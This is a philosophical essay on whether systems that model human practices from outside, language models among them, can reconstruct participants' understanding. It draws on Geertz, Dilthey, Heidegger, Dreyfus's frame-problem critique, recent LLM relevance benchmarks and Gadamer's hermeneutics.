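# Whether a System That Represents Human Practices from Outside Can Reconstruct Human Understanding

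## The question and the two standpoints

A practice is a shared, learned way of doing something, such as greeting a neighbour or arguing a case in court, with standards by which participants judge a performance right or wrong. An outsider can describe or model a practice from its observable record, but philosophers and social scientists have argued for over a century about how much of the participants' understanding this can recover. Participants understand the practice by living in it, and they leave much of what they understand unstated. Phenomenologists (philosophers who describe experience as people live it), hermeneutic philosophers (who study interpretation) and sociologists of knowledge have held that nobody can reconstruct that understanding from outside. Critics have made this argument against artificial intelligence since the 1960s, and it now extends to language models, which learn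 mostly from what people have written.

### A twitch, a wink and a parody

Writers on this question still use an example that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle devised and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. In Geertz's retelling in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend to share a conspiracy. The movements are identical, so an observer who registered only the movements, as a camera does, could not tell them apart. Yet the winker has acted on purpose, addressed a particular person, sent a definite message, used a code that his society already had, and kept the rest of the company from knowing. He does all this by moving his eyelid, because winking is moving it on purpose where a public code makes that count as a signal.

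A third boy mocks the wink as clumsy by performing an exaggerated one for his friends. He contracts the same eyelid, but to ridicule somebody. If he doubts his skill as a mimic, he may rehearse at home before a mirror. The original winker may have been faking, to make bystanders believe in a plot that did not exist, in which case the third boy is parodying a fake wink. Ryle called "rapidly contracting his right eyelids" a thin description. A thick description includes what the act means to those involved: the boy is practising a parody of a friend who fakes a wink to deceive bystanders.

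The observer records what happens and looks for regularities in it. For the participant, the eyelid's movement already counts as something, such as an invitation or a joke at a friend's expense. Ryle's example shows only that the movement alone doesn't determine which act was performed. His camera records just the eyelid. An observer who filmed the whole afternoon, including the friend's grin and any mischief that followed, would be much better able to identify the act.

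According to Descombes's *A confusion of tongues* (2002), Ryle and Geertz did not mean quite the same thing by "thick description". For Ryle, a thick description is a thin one with adverbs added, such as "he contracted his eyelid deliberately" or "mockingly". For Geertz, the anthropologist never has a thin description to start from and works among conflicting interpretations from the beginning. If Ryle is right, an outsider is missing some facts and might go and collect them, but if Geertz is right, there is no neutral record to add them to.

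Geertz's own example is set in the highlands of Morocco in 1912. Robbers from a Berber tribe had attacked the shop of a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under the local system of trade pacts, he could claim several times the value of his stolen goods. He and the sheikh who was his partner in the pact set out with a few armed men and seized the flocks of the robbers' tribe. The tribesmen rode out to fight, but when they saw who had taken the sheep, they negotiated instead, and the two sides settled on five hundred sheep as damages. French officers heard Cohen come home with his flock, refused to believe his story, accused him of spying for the rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep. Both Berber groups had treated the raid as a step in a claim for damages. The officers misunderstood it, even though they had the sheep in front of them and Cohen's own account of how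 he got them.

### Explaining and understanding

An older form of the contrast comes from Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911), a German philosopher who wanted to give history and the social sciences a foundation of their own. Natural scientists explain a phenomenon by breaking it into elements, supposing laws that govern them, and deriving what happens. Dilthey thought that human life also calls for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008) recounts that, in an essay of 1894, he wrote that people explain by intellect alone but understand with all the powers of the mind working together. A physicist has to suppose how events are connected, whereas someone who lives through a quarrel experiences the insult, the anger and the wish to hit back as already connected.

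Dilthey did not draw a sharp line here. He accepted causal explanation in psychology and economics and expected to find laws for particular parts of social life, though not for history as a whole. When his rival Wilhelm Windelband proposed dividing the sciences into those that seek laws and those that study unique events, Dilthey replied that linguists and economists seek laws too.

Dilthey changed his mind about where understanding begins. In 1894 he held that it begins with one's own lived experience. By 1900 he thought that other people are accessible only from the outside, through what they say, make and do, and that we understand them by supplying the inner life behind these signs. People even come to know themselves in this way. Taken alone, this view is encouraging for an outsider, because everyone works from signs. But around 1910 Dilthey added an account of why people read the signs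 so easily. From earliest childhood they grow up among things that others have already arranged for common purposes. A room with chairs in it makes sense to a child because people with goals and a sense of order have given each object its place. A passer-by who sees someone pick up a hammer beside some nails and boards assumes that the person is about to do some carpentry, and ordinarily needs no theory to reach that conclusion. The interpreter must turn to wider evidence and inference only when the common meaning fails through an inconsistency or ambiguity, as a scholar does with an obscure line of verse.

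Together, those two late ideas raise the question about machines. A computer receives signs, so if understanding is only a matter of working from signs, a program might manage it. But understanding may also require a background, meaning the skills, habits and assumptions that let people make sense of a situation without thinking about them. A computer had no childhood in which to acquire this background, so somebody would have to supply it or the program would have to acquire it in some other way.

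Computer scientists invited the comparison by using the word "understanding". MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, addressed to the American defence research agency, listed "machine understanding" of ordinary text among the laboratory's immediate goals. *Computers and Comprehension*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation by Kochen, MacKay and colleagues, required any system that understands to have "something equivalent to an internal model of what is understood". Such a model is a representation, and the critics disputed whether a representation could ever be enough. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, set a lower requirement, arguing that how much understanding suffices depends on the purpose of the conversation and that absolute understanding is impossible for humans and machines alike. The exchange with hermeneutics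 has recently resumed. Nerlich (2025), in *Understanding computational hermeneutics*, discusses a large group of scholars, led from the Alan Turing Institute in London, who draw on Dilthey and his successor Hans-Georg Gadamer in work on generative AI.

### What "reconstruct" can mean

A good part of the quarrel comes from one verb. To reconstruct the participants' understanding of a practice may mean any of these:

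- predicting what participants will do or say;
- stating what their acts mean to them;
- being able to take part as they do.

Legal philosophers have worked out a version of the same division. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), asked what it is for a group to have a rule, and Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, distinguishes the standpoints Hart had in mind. One example is the rule that men take off their hats in church. A behaviourist observer counts the men who keep their hats on and notes what happens to them, and might predict next Sunday's behaviour very well. Another observer reports that the members of this church accept a rule about hats, which is a statement about their attitudes that the observer can make without accepting the rule. A member who tells a visitor "You ought to take off your hat" is applying the rule. To accept a rule, on Shapiro's reading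 of Hart, is to intend to conform to it, to criticise people who do not, to let others make the same criticism, and to express that criticism in words like "ought" and "wrong".

Shapiro also warns against confusing acceptance with mere membership. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who obeys the law only to escape punishment, and this man lives inside the legal system as much as anyone. So "taking part as they do" is imprecise, since participants do not all take part with the same attitude.

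Anthropologists noticed the gap between these senses well before language models existed. Ward Goodenough defined a society's culture as whatever one has to know or believe to behave acceptably to its members. Describing a culture then means writing out rules that would let a stranger pass for a native. Readers of such rules soon argued over whether they captured what the natives thought or were, in Geertz's phrase, "clever simulations, logically equivalent but substantively different". Geertz rejected the whole approach. He wrote that knowing how to wink is not winking, just as violin playing is neither the player's skill nor the violin. If he is right, even a perfect command of the rules leaves something out, because a wink needs a person with something to share and someone to share it with.

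Writers on machines often prove one of the three things and conclude another. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) criticises AI developers for thin description, because they infer people's values from behaviour and stated preferences. One of the paper's examples is Geertz's study of the Balinese cockfight, where a man may stake much of a year's income, at even odds, on a bird that is visibly outmatched. This is foolish as a bet, but it makes sense to the people there as a display of allegiance and a way to save face. The example shows that an observer who looks only at the money will miss the meaning, but not that outsiders are unable to state it, since Geertz was himself an outsider and did so.

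Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful, arguing in *Meaning Is Not A Metric* that language models can at least partly automate thick description. Their example is the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous waters in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. Prices do not explain these voyages, which the islanders made because the objects symbolized achievement and social standing. The paper explicitly sets aside the debate over whether the models really understand the text they generate. Citing it as evidence that a machine understands the Kula as a trader did would therefore assume, without argument, that a system that can state what a practice means also understands it as someone taking part does.

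It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer from a model's lack of standing in human practices that it will perform poorly. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that a language model has no such standing, since it undertakes no commitments and the people who use its output bear all the responsibility for it. According to the paper, greater capability would not change this, and no behavioural test could detect a change, because standing is a position among people who hold one another to account. But if no test bears on standing, then a model's lack of standing is no evidence of how it will do on a test. A model without standing might still predict when people wink and correctly explain why.

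### The machines in question

In the early decades of AI, programmers wrote down facts and rules by hand. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) describes a celebrated program that carried out typed English commands about toy blocks on a simulated table. Weizenbaum's conversation program ELIZA also relied on hand-written patterns, which it used to pick key words out of a typed sentence and turn them into a reply. In such programs, the outside representation is an engineer's own description of some part of life, and the engineer has to think of everything that matters. Winograd later came to doubt, along with Fernando Flores, whether AI was possible at all. *Hermeneutics* (Mallery, Hurwitz and Duffy, 1986) reviews both this pessimism and an earlier proposal in which Winograd drew on hermeneutics constructively.

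Other researchers built robots, and later software agents, that act in an environment and respond to it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Fenoglio places in the same line of thought as the philosophical critics, proposed doing without internal representation altogether. More recently, Yann LeCun has called for systems that learn about the physical world through embodied experience. Such machines have an environment, but it is less obvious that they have a society.

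A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers that developers set by training it on text. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle 2024) describes how software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far, and training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After "the cat sat on the", for example, the network should give "mat" a relatively high probability. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Developers usually then train the model further, often on people's judgements of its answers, to make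 it helpful and keep it within guidelines. Schüle thinks this later training controls the output without much changing how the network represents language, but notes that other philosophers disagree.

These kinds now mix, since developers also put language models in control of robots and software tools. But text differs from the recordings of Ryle's camera because its writers have already interpreted what they describe. The camera records only the movement of an eyelid, which could be a wink or a twitch. A novelist or letter-writer who mentions a wink has already judged that it was one, so a language model learns from a record full of participants' interpretations. How much of human understanding a model can reconstruct from such a record is an open question, and it differs from the question about the camera.

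### The argument against reconstruction

The argument can be roughly illustrated by how a child learns to wink. The child learns without explicit rules, by sharing secrets, misjudging a few and watching friends react. Once good at it, the child no longer notices most of what there was to learn, such as whom one may wink at, how long is too long, and why a wink at a funeral would shock people. Adults rarely write such things down because their readers already know them, so a system that learns from the written record misses whatever it leaves out. The child also wanted to keep friends and avoid embarrassment, which made some details matter and others not. A system with nothing at stake might copy the behavior well enough to pass without understanding its point.

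That paragraph contains two arguments. The first is about gaps in the record, and it is partly empirical, because more text might fill the gaps or a clever enough reader might infer what the writers left unsaid. The second would stand even if the record were complete, because it treats understanding as a way of being involved in something, and no amount of information constitutes involvement. Those who make the second argument disagree about what the involvement consists in. For Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher who became the best-known critic of early AI, it was skilled, bodily dealings with the world. For Fenoglio, it is having standing among people who can challenge and sanction one another. Pinell, whose view *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) summarises, draws on Gadamer and finds four things missing from language models: groundedness in the world, genuine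 understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. Whether language models can have genuine understanding is the question in dispute, so listing it as missing does not help to answer that question. The other three conditions could be examined separately.

All this applies to human strangers too. Geertz quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein on travellers in a country with entirely strange traditions, who may master the language and still not understand the people. Wittgenstein writes, "We cannot find our feet with them." Such travellers have bodies and had childhoods, though somewhere else. Although Geertz made a career of ethnography, he thought that an ethnographer's attempt to find his feet never more than distantly succeeds.

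## Phenomenology: understanding belongs to those who live in a world

Wittgenstein's travellers have mastered the language of a strange country and still do not understand its people. More facts about the country might not help them. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) gave the most influential account of what else they could be missing. In *Being and Time* (1927), he argued that people are busy with things and with one another from the start, and that the things already matter to them. He called this way of existing being-in-the-world, and he denied that people begin as minds that observe objects and then work out what the objects are for.

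A "world" here is an organised body of equipment, purposes, skills and practices, as in "the world of business" or "the world of the theatre". In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus distinguished the world of physics from the universe that physicists study, which is a set of related facts. Being pleased with a result makes sense in the former but not the latter.

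### The hammer and the city

Dreyfus argues in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) that describing a hammer as a wooden handle with a metal head, used for hammering, leaves out most of what makes it a hammer: its relation to nails and other equipment, the point of building things, and the skill it takes to use one. In a society without nails or carpentry, the same object would be a weight on a stick. An engineer who adds the label "for hammering" to a stored description has added one more fact, which can't be understood without the rest of carpentry.

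Heidegger also noticed that a carpenter who is working well hardly perceives the hammer. Dreyfus gives the similar example of a person who uses a door to leave a room without experiencing it as a door. Heidegger called this way of being readiness-to-hand and contrasted it with presence-at-hand, which is how a thing appears to someone who stands back and inspects it. When the hammer breaks, as Shakeri (2026) recounts in *The Metaphysics We Train*, the carpenter stops and contemplates it as an object. Heidegger thought that involved use comes first and that detached inspection derives from it. If he was right, anyone who tries to build up the everyday world from descriptions has the order backwards.

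The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961) gave the body a larger role in understanding. A newcomer to a city has to think about where to turn. After some months the streets look different, and the resident feels drawn along the way home. On Merleau-Ponty's account, experience has changed how the city looks to the resident, who doesn't consult stored knowledge of it. When a situation calls for no clear response, or the response turns out badly, the learner comes to see finer differences between situations, responds to them more finely, and learns from those responses in turn. Merleau-Ponty called this loop between an embodied agent and the perceived world the intentional arc. He added that the body tends towards a better grip on its situation without any mental picture of the goal, as when a gallery visitor steps back from a large painting until it looks right.

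### Three readings of "constitute"

Both philosophers held some form of mutual constitution, the thesis that mind and world are each what they are only through their relation to the other. This can mean at least three things, each with different consequences for an outsider.

On a causal reading, people and their surroundings shape each other over time. Carpenters make hammers, and years of hammering change a carpenter's arm and eye. This need not be a problem for an outsider, since scientists routinely model such feedback loops, for example with paired equations for fox and hare populations.

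A constitutive reading concerns what things are. Something is a hammer by virtue of its place in carpentry, and somebody is a carpenter by virtue of working with such tools. This relation is not causal, just as a husband does not cause his wife to be a wife. An outsider who describes the tool without the trade will get it wrong, but might still describe the two correctly together.

The transcendental reading holds that a being must care how its life goes for anything to show up for it as a hammer, or as anything else. *Haugeland's understanding* defends a claim of this kind, that all understanding requires care. Among outsiders, this reading poses a special difficulty only for machines, because human outsiders such as ethnographers also care how their lives go.

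Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch developed a biological version in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which founded the enactive school in cognitive science. They argued that an organism brings forth, or enacts, its world through its history of perceiving and acting, rather than representing a world that already existed. Enactive writers often use the example of a bacterium in sugar water. Sugar is a chemical regardless of what lives nearby, but it is food only for an organism that can digest it and would die without food.

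### The argument and its missing premise

Phenomenologists rarely number their premises. A strong version of their case would run like this:

1. The things in a practice are what they are only through people's involvement with them, and the people are who they are only through the same involvement.
2. To understand a practice as its participants do is to grasp things as they appear within that involvement.
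3. An outside representation comes from the observable record of a practice, and whoever or whatever builds it does not take part.
4. Therefore, no outside representation amounts to the participants' understanding.

The conclusion does not follow. Premise 1 is that mind and world come as a pair, which leaves open whether a third party could model the pair. Being food is a relation between sugar and a bacterium, yet biologists who stand outside that relation have modelled how bacteria swim towards sugar. A coin is money only because people accept it, and people are buyers and sellers only because there is money, but a historian can describe a monetary system that collapsed a thousand years ago. To get from mutual constitution to the impossibility of outside understanding, a defender must also show that what exists only through an involvement can be grasped only by someone involved.

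Some defenders answer that understanding is a skill, not a description. Dreyfus and Dreyfus use the example of everyday physics. A small child plays with liquids and solids for years and learns, case by case, what to do with them. Researchers who tried to write this knowledge out as facts and rules found either that applying the rules took further common sense or that the formulas were too complicated to be in any child's head. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggest that there may be no theory of the everyday world to find.

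That is a serious objection to written descriptions but a much weaker one to machines, because a machine built from a record of human behaviour need not contain a description. Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks in the 1950s, wanted a device that would generate its own abilities by learning, so that nobody had to specify them first. If such a device learned from recordings of a practice, it would have acquired a skill from outside the practice. Researchers would still have to test whether that skill matched the participants' own.

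Other defenders say that significance exists only for a being to whom things matter. Pain, too, exists only for whoever feels it, but a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can recognise a patient who has one, predict what the patient will do and explain why. So even if these defenders are right, a system to which nothing matters might recognise what matters to people and predict and explain what they do, just as a model without standing might predict and explain their winks. The comparison with the doctor is imperfect because the doctor has had other pains and a machine has had none. But defenders who want the stronger conclusion still need a reason to think that a system with nothing at stake will also predict and explain badly.

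Dreyfus had such a reason. He argued that a system which is not in a situation cannot tell which facts about the situation matter.

### A child's birthday party

Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, expected that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, thought the difficulty was knowing which of those facts were relevant at a given moment, rather than storing them. One version of this problem is the frame problem. When something in the world changes, a program has to work out which of its stored facts still hold. If somebody moves a table, the lamp on it moves as well, but the colour of the walls and the capital of France stay the same.

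Minsky proposed a remedy in 1973 that he called a frame, though the frame problem already had its name. A frame in Minsky's sense is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. Its top levels hold whatever is always true of such situations. Its lower levels have slots for the details, which the programmer fills in advance with default values that the program can replace when it gets more information. For a birthday party, the defaults might be presents from the guests and a cake with candles.

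Suppose a program has to advise a girl on what to take to a party. It holds millions of facts, including the price of kites, the boiling point of lead and the host's fear of dogs, and it can't go through them all. The birthday frame helps by listing the few kinds of fact that normally matter, but the program must first identify the occasion as a birthday party. Balloons and cake also turn up at shop openings and retirement parties, so the program must already judge which features are relevant to identifying this occasion. The programmer can add a frame for telling social occasions apart, but to use it the program must recognise that it is dealing with a social occasion rather than a bakery's stockroom or a scene in a film, and that takes another frame. However many frames the programmer adds to determine what is relevant, the program must already have made a judgement of relevance before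 it can use any of them.

Dreyfus concluded that the whole approach was wrong. A child at the party never faces the regress, because she is already in the situation and responds to it without identifying it first. Wittgenstein had raised a similar difficulty about rules, since applying one seems to require further rules.

I think the regress is sound, but it establishes less than Dreyfus took from it.

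The regress argument shows that judgements of relevance cannot all come from consulting an earlier explicit judgement, so at some point something has to respond to the situation without looking anything up. It does not show that whatever responds must be alive or have anything at stake. A programmer can also stop the regress by fixing the outermost frame by hand, but the program then works only where the programmer expected it to. MIT's researchers did this in their "micro-worlds", such as Winograd's table of toy blocks, where the designer had decided in advance everything that could matter.

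Winograd came to accept much of Dreyfus's diagnosis. By 1984 he was writing about "the difficulty of formalizing the commonsense background", and he taught Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford. *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which he wrote with Fernando Flores, gives an example of what this background does. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another replies that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. A stricter definition of "water" wouldn't fix it, because someone worried about damp in the refrigerator might want to hear about the eggplant.

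Winograd and Flores also emphasized breakdown, which Heidegger illustrated with a hammer that fails. People notice parts of their background only when something goes wrong, and then only the parts that bear on the trouble. A designer can write the breakdowns he foresees into a program, but the program will not detect the others. Winograd and Flores concluded that designers should stop trying to build machines that understand and instead build tools to support people's work and conversation. Their argument, like the regress argument, is about what a designer can state in advance.

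### Robots, penguins and a rabbit

Some researchers accepted the criticism and tried to build machines without stored descriptions. By 2007 Dreyfus had examined several of these attempts and harshly criticized most of them, including those he had partly inspired.

Rodney Brooks's robots continually consulted their sensors instead of an internal model of the room. They had no stored description to go out of date, and Brooks thought this removed the frame problem. Dreyfus considered the approach an important advance. But the robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings, chosen by their builders, and they did not learn, so nothing new could become relevant to them. In Dreyfus's view, they therefore avoided the relevance problem without solving it, as an ant might. He was scathing about the next step, a humanoid robot called Cog that was supposed to acquire speech and hand-eye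 coordination and had ended up in a museum.

Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at one another. Agre drew explicitly on Heidegger. Pengi represented roles that any block might fill, such as the block now close enough to kick, rather than particular blocks and their properties. Dreyfus admitted that Agre had understood readiness-to-hand better than he himself had at the time. Dreyfus had thought of it as a class of objects, while Agre saw that it concerned what things are for. Still, Pengi was following a rule when it kicked a nearby block. The programmers had decided beforehand everything that could be relevant, and Pengi learned nothing from playing, so it had no intentional arc.

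Walter Freeman's neuroscientific work on how rabbits smell impressed Dreyfus. When a hungry rabbit sniffs around and finds a carrot, for example, the connections between brain cells that were active together grow stronger. The more the carrot satisfies the rabbit's need, the stronger they become. The next time the rabbit is hungry and meets a similar smell, its whole olfactory bulb (the part of the brain that receives smells) goes into chaotic activity and then settles into a characteristic pattern, as a ball dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Freeman called this pattern an attractor. The rabbit has one for each kind of smell it has learned to care about, and when it learns a new one, all the others shift slightly.

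Freeman's recordings suggested that these patterns follow what a smell means to the rabbit rather than its chemistry. Dreyfus saw this as a physical basis for the intentional arc. The brain does not first register a neutral smell and then search its memory for facts about carrots, so it never has to decide which facts to retrieve. He thought this might even eliminate the hardest form of the relevance problem, in which anything may be relevant to anything else. His example was betting on a horse. The horse's age and past performance are usually enough to go on, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. An experienced bettor who comes across such a fact sees at once that it is relevant.

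Freeman's work is also a problem for the argument against outside representation. He recorded rabbits' brain activity from outside, described rabbit and carrot as a single coupled system, and programmed a model of it on a digital computer. Dreyfus objected to models made of facts and rules, but he welcomed Freeman's as a possible step towards a "genuinely Heideggerian AI". So he did not think that mutual constitution alone prevents a third party from modelling the pair.

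Dreyfus argued that things matter to people in the ways they do because of human needs, desires, pleasures and pains, the size of human bodies and how they move, and a cultural background. He thought a program would need a model of all this to learn to act intelligently in the human world, and that there was no chance of anyone building one.

### What language models did to the argument

Dreyfus made that prediction about machines in general, but he had earlier distinguished between kinds of machine. In 1988 he and his brother argued that symbolic programs were failing because their designers falsely assumed that every domain has a theory. Neural networks don't depend on that assumption, and the brothers thought that if networks succeeded, they might show that Heidegger and the later Wittgenstein had been right, since a network behaves intelligently without relying on a theory of the domain.

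They had a different worry about networks, which must generalise from examples to new cases even though any set of examples allows more than one generalisation. The series 2, 4, 8 may continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the steps grow by two. Most people share a sense of which continuation is reasonable. A designer can restrict a network to generalisations he finds acceptable, but the network then relies on his judgment, which won't carry over to contexts he did not consider. The brothers concluded that to generalise from its own experience as people do, a network would have to share human needs and emotions and have a humanlike body that can be injured.

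Language models have no such body, yet they do much of what the brothers doubted. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, discuss two sentences that a translator must read together: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A system that applies grammatical rules to one sentence at a time may well translate "duck" as a bird. Systems that learn from large amounts of text can use the mention of the football to work out that "duck" is a verb. Centrone and colleagues conclude that the strong performance of language models casts doubt on Dreyfus's criticism, at least as far as behaviour goes.

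These networks avoid the regress because of how they handle context. In a step called attention, the network calculates, for each word, how much weight to give the words around it, using numbers adjusted during training. In the example, "football" can get a large weight when the network processes "duck", without any rule about footballs or any further rule for choosing that rule. Shakeri, who is sympathetic to Heidegger, grants that attention can "zero in" on relevant features without an infinite regress.

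Martin and Williams (2025) argue in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* that the flaw lies in the form of Dreyfus's reasoning. He tended to list the ways a machine might do something and then rule them out. In chess, a machine could search all continuations, which would take far too long, use a mathematical shortcut, which nobody has found, or follow rules of thumb that experts had put into words, which lose what makes experts good. His list left out a method used by Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue searched a great deal, but it also held 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position from one of them came up, it could favour the move that strong players had made there and won with. It could therefore draw on experts' know-how without anyone having put it into words. Martin and Williams regard language models as a larger application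 of the same idea.

The most damaging point against the argument from phenomenology is that skilled people leave traces of their skill in what they do and write, so a machine may learn much of the skill from those traces even if the people could never explain it. The premise that understanding is a skill therefore does not show that outsiders cannot acquire it.

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested how well models select what is relevant. Oka gave 13 models a list of ten facts about a city, such as a building about to collapse and mimosa in bloom, and asked which of them mattered to someone walking to the library. Several of the larger commercial models scored high. But Oka had already done most of the selecting by limiting the list to ten facts, and the problem Dreyfus raised was how to find what is relevant among millions of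 facts that nobody has listed.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 is a better test, because it leaves out the fact that matters. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) calls this a clean modern example of the frame problem.

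*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions more systematically. On 142 everyday problems with an unstated constraint, 14 models chose correctly 84.2% of the time on average, but only 61.5% of the time when the constraint was that some object had to be present, as in the car wash case. Because a model could also score well by always picking the cautious option, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the constraint, for instance by changing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. The score was how often a model chose the cautious option with the constraint minus how often it did so without it, so a perfect score is 1. Human raters scored 0.867, which is somewhat inflated because their ratings had also been used to select the questions. The ten models tested scored between 0.410 and 0.876, with one, DeepSeek V4 Pro,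 slightly above the humans.

These figures do not fit the prediction that a system outside every situation would be lost, but they leave room for a more modest suspicion about how the models reach their answers. Li and colleagues tested seven models whose internal probabilities can be inspected, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Somebody who sees that the car must be there will say "drive" at any distance. In all seven models, the preference for walking fell as the distance grew, along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven recommended walking at 100 metres and changed to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In these models, at least, the need for the car was one factor among others, although it should have settled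 the answer.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tried to trigger this failure as often as possible. They wrote 1,145 requests that rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers kept the items that a strong model had failed. The more telling result is that the models usually got the underlying facts right when asked about them without the distracting task. This is close to what Dreyfus had told Minsky, that a machine may have the fact it needs and fail to use it.

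Wu and colleagues also report that adding a simple instruction recovers much of the lost performance, which would suggest that the problem is shallow. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because every item in their set contains a trap, and an instruction that merely makes a model more likely to treat any question as a trap will raise its score. When Li and colleagues tried similar instructions on their paired questions, only one of twelve comparisons showed a real gain.

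Dreyfus's case against explicit rules holds up fairly well, since the systems that succeeded are not made of rules. His claim that a machine needs a humanlike body before it can tell what is relevant does not, at least for matters that people write about. A defender can reply that the models draw on the bodily experience of the people whose writing they learned from. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) suggests something like this when it says that language models exploit the "sediment" of human life in language. This explanation is plausible, but accepting it means conceding that a system can get a sense of relevance from a record of a life without living that life. Not all readers of Heidegger think that the body is the place to start, either. *Being-in-the-World-Model*, a Substack essay, argues that language models may be closer to having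 a world in his sense than systems that learn physics, because his "world" is a web of meanings.

The remaining premise is that significance exists only for a being to whom things matter. Shakeri defends it by shifting the question from whether a machine can perform the task to what it is doing when it performs it. He answers that attention calculates relevance without caring about it. He adds that a model can assign 60% confidence to one interpretation and 40% to another, but cannot recognise that a situation calls for commitment rather than a probability. He offers no test of this, and he presents his reading of Heidegger into the mathematics as an interpretation, not a literal identity. His view may be correct as an account of what understanding is, but it implies nothing about performance.

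Ackermann and Emanuilov do try to connect the lack of care to performance. They argue that language models state falsehoods because words in them relate only to other words, without the sense of time, mood and concern that steadies human understanding. Their main example is a request to explain what Aristotle learned from Galileo, who lived some nineteen centuries after him. They say a model without a sense of historical time will respond with a fluent story. They then concede that current models are less likely to make this mistake, but attribute the improvement to added layers that hide the defect. This makes the theory very hard to test, because they can take errors as confirmation and still attribute correct answers to the added layers. Schuering and Schmid argue similarly in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, a short review from 2024. They find that AI has not completely disproved Dreyfus,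 because systems that appear to reason morally do so in an "almost imposter-type way".

Enactive writers mostly avoid that difficulty, because their claim is about the interaction and not the quality of the output. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) argues that a conversation with a language model is not participatory sense-making, the enactive term for two people working out a meaning together. It concludes that the human partner has to do more of the work of keeping the conversation meaningful. Durt, Froese and Fuchs hold a similar view, that people make sense of patterns the model supplies.

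Other researchers have started to treat the missing conditions as a specification. The enactive theorists Birhane and McGann hold that using language as people do requires a body, participation in an activity that others help to regulate, and precariousness, meaning that things can go badly for the speaker. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) turns these into three properties that engineers could build into an artificial agent and inspect, and it requires all three together. According to the paper, existing language agents that negotiate and plan in words have the participation but neither the body nor the precariousness. Dreyfus asked for much the same in 2007, though he thought nobody would ever supply it. Meeting this specification would not show whether a risk designed by an engineer mattered to the agent or was only one more quantity for it to keep above zero.

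## Hermeneutics: understanding is historical and comes through dialogue

Dreyfus took Heidegger's "understanding" to be practical skill, such as knowing how to use hammers and doors. Hooke (2023), in *Martin Heidegger's Concept of Understanding (Verstehen)*, objects that this makes the argument vulnerable to AI's successes, because anyone who defines understanding by what it achieves has little basis for denying that a machine understands once it achieves the same things. Heidegger's student Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002) developed the idea differently. He considered how people understand an old text or a person who disagrees with them, and thought this depends above all on history and conversation.

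### A sentence in an old letter

Suppose a student reads this sentence in an English letter of 1740: "Mr Hall's enthusiasm has alarmed his family." She takes "enthusiasm" to mean keen interest, so she reads on to find out what Hall is so keen on. A few lines later the writer mentions that Hall has left his shop to preach in a field, and she decides that his hobby is religion. Then the writer remarks that Hall takes his own thoughts for messages from God, and that an uncle had the same complaint. Now she has to reconsider the first sentence. In the eighteenth century, "enthusiasm" commonly meant a false belief that God was inspiring one directly. Hall's family thinks he is deluded, not just too keen on a hobby, and the letter she first read as gossip now seems more like a report of an illness.

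The student used a guess about the whole letter to work out what one word meant, then used later words to correct the guess. This is the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader understands the parts of a text through the whole, and the whole only through its parts. Friedrich Schleiermacher, who turned the interpretation of scripture and the classics into a general theory of understanding, described it in the early nineteenth century. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* notes that the phrase occurs in lectures the philologist August Boeckh gave in 1809. It is a circle only in a loose sense. Unlike someone who argues in a circle, the student ended with a belief about Hall that she did not have at the start.

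Nothing here rules out a machine, since a language model also uses the surrounding words to process each word. A model trained on plenty of eighteenth-century prose may even start with the older sense. But Heidegger and Gadamer were more interested in where the first guess comes from.

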